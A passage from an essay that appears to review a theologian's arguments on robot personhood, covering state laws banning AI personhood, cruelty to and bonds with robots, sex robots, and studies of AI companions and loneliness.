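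DeBaets wants designers to put human flourishing first "so that robotic flourishing can follow", so she thinks a robot could have a good of its own. If engineers someday built a robot that suffered, she could say that whoever hurt it had wronged it. Smith could call that robot a psychological person, but he reserves natural rights for humans, and his reason for considering robots is the harm to us. His wording therefore doesn't explain how the robot itself would be wronged. It has the same problem with dogs, which suffer and aren't human. DeBaets has the better account here, though it applies to no robot that Smith discusses.

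### The law in late 2026

In his first book, Smith credited the European Parliament with foresight about robot personhood. In February 2017 the Parliament had asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". As that wording suggests, the aim was to settle who pays for accidents, not to protect human dignity. Hundreds of AI and robotics experts signed an open letter against the idea. Siraganian reports in *Tool or Colleague?* that later EU proposals dropped it.

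Some American states have gone further and begun to rule out AI personhood. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee followed on 28 April 2026. FastDemocracy, a site that tracks bills, summarises the Tennessee law as excluding AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the word "person" in the state code. Oklahoma's House passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but LegiList's *HB 3546* lists no enactment, and its last recorded action is from 21 April. As of June, bills were also pending in Missouri, South Carolina and Washington.

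Some measures against AI personhood began with other concerns. The sponsor in Washington was reacting to voters in the city of Everett, who had given a river legal rights. His bill bars personhood for AI, weather and astronomical objects, among other things. Missouri and South Carolina use the same list, copied from Utah's law. The Regulatory Review objects that none of these measures expires or provides for scientific review. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law in court, and the case was still pending in June.

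Ohio's bill comes closest to Smith's subject, because its sponsor, the Republican Thaddeus Claggett, argues from the image of God. He told reporters that the *imago dei* separates humans from any synthetic intelligence, however advanced. Ohio Capital Journal's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) reports that he wants to end "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a legal defence. The bill would bar AI systems from marrying, owning property, running a company or bearing liability, and would make the user or owner responsible for any harm (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*).

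The bill has not passed. A House committee that Claggett chairs gave it three hearings, and the committee's page shows no vote. In November 2026, *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline* (Ford, 2026) reported that eight AI bills were pending in the committee and that Ohio was unlikely to pass major AI rules that year.

Claggett and Smith start from the same doctrine and both want to protect people, but they reach opposite conclusions about the law. Claggett is guarding against the more definite harm. Someone injured by a machine needs a human or a company to sue, and the accountability in Smith's first proposal could make that harder. But Claggett's bill also declares AI systems nonsentient for all legal purposes, and he says it defines what will "forever and always" be so. A legislature can't make a machine unconscious by voting, but it can decide who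 counts as a legal person, so it could ban personhood for machines without that declaration.

Smith could still get much of what he wants in these states. Tennessee's definition of "person" wouldn't obviously stop its legislature from making it an offence to torment a household robot, just as state law protects dogs without making them persons.

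## Anthropomorphism and relationships with social robots

People anthropomorphise machines, attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to them. Smith accepts that today's machines have none of these, but he thinks the bonds people form with them matter morally because one party to each bond is human. His reason for making it an offence to torment a household robot would likewise concern the tormentor.

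### Bonds with machines that only compute

Some soldiers have gone further than the crews who treated the Phalanx gun as a colleague. After a squad of US troops lost a bomb-disposal robot called Boomer in action, they awarded it medals and fired a 21-gun salute, according to the World Economic Forum (2021). Although such robots don't look human or act on their own, soldiers look after and repair them as if they were pets, as MIT Media Lab's *What interacting with robots might reveal about human nature* describes.

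So people can bond with a machine that doesn't resemble a person. Keeping robots unlike us wouldn't prevent these bonds, though Smith's fear for the image of God might seem a reason to try it. Explaining how the machines work probably wouldn't prevent them either, since the soldiers knew Boomer was a machine.

In an interview with Lalji (2015), *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?*, Kate Darling warned that empathy for lifelike things could put lives at risk. For example, a soldier who had grown fond of a robot might hesitate to send it towards a bomb.

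### Injury to the person who does it

Sprinkle asks, "Is it okay to punch a robot in the face?" in *Robot Theology, AI, and Sex Robots*, the notes to a podcast episode with Smith. The argument of Smith's second book implies that it isn't, because punching a robot morally injures the person who does it. A social robot behaves enough like a human for people to respond to it as one, so someone who is cruel to it is practicing cruelty to a human.

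Aquinas, Kant and Locke made much the same argument about animals, and Darling extends it to robots, as a Times Higher Education review of her book *The New Breed* explains.

According to *Robotic Persons V*, Smith regards abusing a humanlike robot, or even a doll, as a form of self-harm that corrupts a person's character. He seems to think that enjoying the cruelty makes people worse even if they never go on to mistreat anyone, and he also fears that the habit could lead to crimes against people. No experiment could refute the claim about character, which is a moral judgement, but the claim about crime is testable.

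Both claims condemn cruelty to robots, but not all damage to them. On this account, an engineer who crash-tests a robot or a soldier who drives one onto a mine does nothing wrong. Since the argument also covers dolls, "moral consideration" here amounts to a limit on how people may behave.

Reader's charge of diluted human exceptionalism does little to weaken this position as long as robots feel nothing, because they cannot be hurt. The charge would be much stronger if a robot could suffer, and the blogger calls it an "ethical oversight" that Smith leaves no room for robots as real victims.

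### Whether cruelty spreads to people

In an experiment often cited in this debate, Darling asked people to strike hexbugs, small toy robots that scuttle like insects. Lalji reports that people who had heard a backstory about their hexbug often hesitated longer, and that more empathetic people also tended to hesitate more. This suggests that people's empathy affects how they treat robots, but Smith needs evidence of the reverse, that how people treat robots affects their empathy.

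For *Why Do Children Abuse Robots?* (2016), Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues interviewed 23 children who had seriously abused a humanoid robot in a Japanese shopping mall, in some cases by kicking or punching it. Most of them saw the robot as humanlike, and about half believed that it could perceive what they were doing. So the belief that the robot was a mere object doesn't explain their cruelty. But the study was small and didn't follow the children to see how they treated one another.

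There is much more data on violent video games, though it applies to social robots only by analogy. In 2020 Aaron Drummond and colleagues pooled 28 studies that had followed about 21,000 young people over time. The correlation between playing aggressive games and later aggression was about 0.06, so differences in play accounted for less than half a per cent of the differences in aggression. In 2018 Anna Prescott and colleagues had pooled 24 such studies, with more than 17,000 participants, and found a link of about 0.08 after adjusting for other influences, which they considered small but real.

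A robot that flinches in the same room might affect people more than a figure on a screen. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to mistreat or look after a humanlike robot, preferably for weeks, and then compare how the two groups treated other people. Neither the hexbug experiment nor the mall study did this. For now, the closest evidence suggests a small effect at most, and Smith would have a stronger case with the claim about character.

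### Sex robots and consent

Smith expects sex robots to exist and doesn't call for a ban. He wants manufacturers to build robots that can evaluate and refuse a proposed encounter, and he wants the robots to have the right to refuse. He writes that sex partners without consent, choice, respect or commitment "will always erode the sexual virtue". His first book rejects "sex as a social right", a phrase Kirkus Reviews quotes. On that view, a robot's refusal wouldn't deprive its owner of anything he was owed.

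Smith objects to sex robots because of what they would teach their users. A selfish lover gets rejected by human partners and may have to change. A robot that never refuses removes that pressure, and its owner may start to expect the same compliance from his wife. Smith also opposes giving robots to people with abusive desires, such as paedophiles, as a supposedly harmless outlet. He thinks that practising on a realistic substitute would strengthen the desire.

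Smith's proposal to let robots say no could backfire, because it gives an abusive user the chance to override a refusal. Premier Christianity's *Why it's time to start talking about sex robots* discusses a report that raised the possibility that robots could mimic clear non-consent, and shares its concern that such robots might reinforce the behaviour of would-be rapists. The robot would therefore need to shut down when it refuses, not just protest.

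The meaning of the robot's "yes" is also a problem. People widely accept that sex requires valid consent, which children and animals lack the mental capacity to give. Robots lack it too, so the same rule seems to forbid sex with them, a puzzle that Eskens tries to resolve in *Is Sex With Robots Rape?*. If Smith counts a programmed refusal as a moral decision, he should count a programmed acceptance as consent, which he would surely be reluctant to do. He could say that neither counts and that the refusal is a safety device, like a lock that stops a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. The user would still be refused, which is what the argument requires. But a safety device isn't a moral agent and doesn't need rights.

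The blogger asks why Smith treats robots as moral agents in the bedroom but denies that they could be moral agents on the battlefield, where he says war "is not reducible to mathematical computation". As Smith words them, these positions contradict each other. His policies are easier to reconcile than his reasons, because mistakes in the two settings have very different consequences. A robot that wrongly refuses sex disappoints its owner, whereas one that misidentifies a target may kill a family. Smith could want machines in both settings to be designed not to act in uncertain cases, and he could say so without calling them moral agents in either.

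### Robots as animals, friends and ministers

Smith prefers to compare robots with animals, as Darling (2022) does in *The New Breed*. Darling argues that comparing robots with humans makes it seem inevitable that they will replace us, and hides the choices people have about how to design and use them. People have used oxen to plough fields, pigeons to carry messages and dolphins to find underwater mines. These animals sense the world and make decisions differently from us, so they have added to human abilities and relationships without replacing them. Darling is comparing the roles of robots and animals, not their inner lives, and writes that animals can feel but robots "suffer no differently than a kitchen blender".

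In the Behavioral Scientist interview *What Our Pets Can Tell Us About Our Future With Robots*, Darling points out that nobody worries that an uncle's new dog will replace his human relationships. She is right, but partly because dogs can't talk. A machine that remembers the uncle's stories and answers at midnight competes with his friends as a dog doesn't. Companies also sell these machines to make money for shareholders. Darling recognizes this difference, and says that what keeps her up at night is "whether the company that makes the sex robot can exploit you".

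Smith's rule for friendship fits her comparison. Reader reports his conclusion that robot friendships can supplement human ones but shouldn't replace them, since that would devalue human friendship. Smith applies the same rule to carers and clergy. In the interview with U.S. Catholic, he compared AI in ministry to online church, which he sees as a supplement to meeting in person, and said he would like to see AI used much as people use therapy dogs. He suspects that people sometimes trust machines more than each other because a machine "takes off that layer of vulnerability". A hospital patient might tell a robot something he would be ashamed to tell his pastor, but by Smith's rule the robot still shouldn't replace the pastor's visits.

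Reader asks whether friendships with non-humans might sometimes be more reliable than those with humans. They might be for someone whose friends have let him down, but that reliability could end if the manufacturer goes out of business or changes the software.

The rule is also unclear about people who have nobody. If no one visits a man, a robot can't displace his visitors, but it would be his only company and so, in one sense, a substitute. Smith would do better to ask whether the robot leaves the man with less human company than he would have without it. Under that rule, a lonely man could keep his robot, and his church would still have a duty to visit him.

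### A companion robot for a widower

A hypothetical case makes Reader's list of Smith's four tests for technology easier to judge. A 79-year-old widower lives alone, and his son buys him a talking robot that reminds him to take his pills, asks about his late wife and is available whenever he can't sleep.

God's moral law comes first, and no commandment forbids keeping a robot. But if the robot falsely tells its owner each morning that it missed him, the company that scripted the line may be breaking the commandment against false witness. Smith also warns against worshipping new technologies, though chatting with a robot over breakfast falls well short of worship.

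The test of love depends heavily on what other people do. The robot might prompt the widower to ring his sister, which would help. It might also reassure his son so well that he visits once a month instead of every Sunday. The widower would then have lost company without having withdrawn from anyone. Smith has a similar worry, that children will neglect their duty to elderly parents if robots look after them. The blogger replies that people already pay others to do this, and that those who don't care now won't care any less. That is probably right about indifferent children, but it is less convincing about a busy son who visits partly out of guilt, because the robot relieves the guilt.

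Stewardship is easier to satisfy. The robot uses some electricity and metal, and probably costs less than a dog. But if its maker goes bankrupt, the robot may become scrap, and the widower would be bereaved again.

Reader finds issues of surveillance and outside control in Smith's chapter on friendship, and the test of liberty and conscience raises the same issues. The robot has a microphone in a grieving man's home, and whoever owns the robot could use what he says to sell him things. The robot passes the test only if he can switch it off, knows who can hear him and can cancel the subscription without pressure.

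The same robot could therefore pass in one home and fail in another. Smith words the tests as requirements, so failing one should be enough to reject a technology. Read strictly, the tests would also exclude many ordinary phones, which collect data about their owners. If he means them as considerations to weigh, he needs to say how much cheerfulness could offset a given amount of surveillance.

### Chatbots and human company

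Much of the evidence on whether artificial companions supplement or displace human company concerns chatbots. Baggot writes in *AI Companions* that platforms such as Replika and Character.AI reach hundreds of millions of people and explicitly promise friendship and love. Russell Moore, a columnist at *Christianity Today*, predicts that the spread of such companions "will make loneliness and disconnection worse". He wants the church to be ready with an alternative, whereas Smith hopes to find a use for the machines.

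The trials support Smith on effects measured within minutes. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned people to chat with an AI companion, talk to a person or watch online videos. The AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as the person did, and more than the videos. But we can't infer from relief straight after a chat whether someone will have more or fewer friends in a year.

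In a longer trial published in 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI gave 981 people access to ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voice modes, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. Discussing personal matters left people slightly lonelier than choosing their own topics. Heavier users were lonelier, depended more on the chatbot and socialized less with other people.

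That last result looks like displacement, but lonely people may have used the chatbot more, since participants chose how much to use it beyond a daily minimum. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether having one was better than having none.

The largest recent survey has the same difficulty. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. According to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026), a third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. They might have turned to AI because they were lonely, AI might have drawn them away from their friends, or something else, such as moving to a new town, might have caused both. Gallup notes that its results "do not establish whether AI companionship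 supplements or substitutes for human relationships", which we would need to know to apply Smith's rule.

Other survey findings make it unlikely that AI companions have replaced human friendships wholesale so far. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with AI companions must have had one too. In most countries, users most often rated their AI companionship as medium quality, although almost half of Australian users rated it highly, compared with 12% in Poland.

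Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports on a survey of young people in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. More than a third had an AI companion, and most of those who did found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. This supports Smith's remark about vulnerability. It also shows how a supplement to friendship could become a substitute without anyone deciding that it should, if people take their troubles to the machine first and then have less to tell their friends.

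### Robots with bodies

Results for chatbots may not apply to robots, which take up space in a room and can be seen and touched by other people. Hayley Robinson and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 2013 with Paro, a robotic baby seal, and 40 residents of a care facility in New Zealand. Half had two sessions a week with the seal for 12 weeks, and the others had their normal activities. Loneliness fell in the Paro group compared with the other group. Residents also talked to the seal and touched it more than they did the facility's dog, and more of them joined in conversations about it.

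This result is close to what Smith hopes for, and it supports Darling's comparison better than the chatbot studies do. But the trial was small, and Paro doesn't talk. Residents also met the seal in groups and could discuss it with each other, whereas the widower has his robot to himself.

### Icons and idols

Jordan Wales, a theologian at Hillsdale College, offers a Christian account that would give this difference great weight. *The Icon and the Idol* (Wales, 2023) derives the idea of a person from the Trinity, the Christian belief that God is three persons in an eternal relationship of self-giving. On this view, a person is someone who can give himself to another. Robots have no inner life, so they have no self to give. This definition is much stricter than Smith's idea of a person as a character in a story, and it would exclude the household robot that Smith expects families to treat as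 one of their own.

Wales argues that a robot can be an "icon" that directs people back to relationships with each other and so to God, or an "idol" that takes the place of human companions and reflects its user's own aims back at him. He doesn't conclude that Christians should avoid robots. He takes an example of each kind from medieval legends. In one legend robots bring people together, and in another they are ambiguous romantic partners. He also discusses a Renaissance robot that prayed, and suggests it could represent the prayers of particular people in a religious community without replacing those people.

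Wales's account gives Smith's rule about substitutes a reason that it otherwise lacks. Smith says that replacing human friends would devalue them, but Wales can explain that the replacement wouldn't give something of itself or have aims of its own, as a friend does. His account also explains why a sex robot that refuses wouldn't be enough, since its acceptance still wouldn't be a gift even if it could frustrate its owner's wishes.

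Wales's account depends on robots having no inner life, so he would have to reconsider it if a robot ever had one. His charge that robots mirror their users is also less true of some designs than others. A robot that keeps reminding the widower to ring his sister isn't mirroring his aims, especially if he would rather stay in and talk to the robot.
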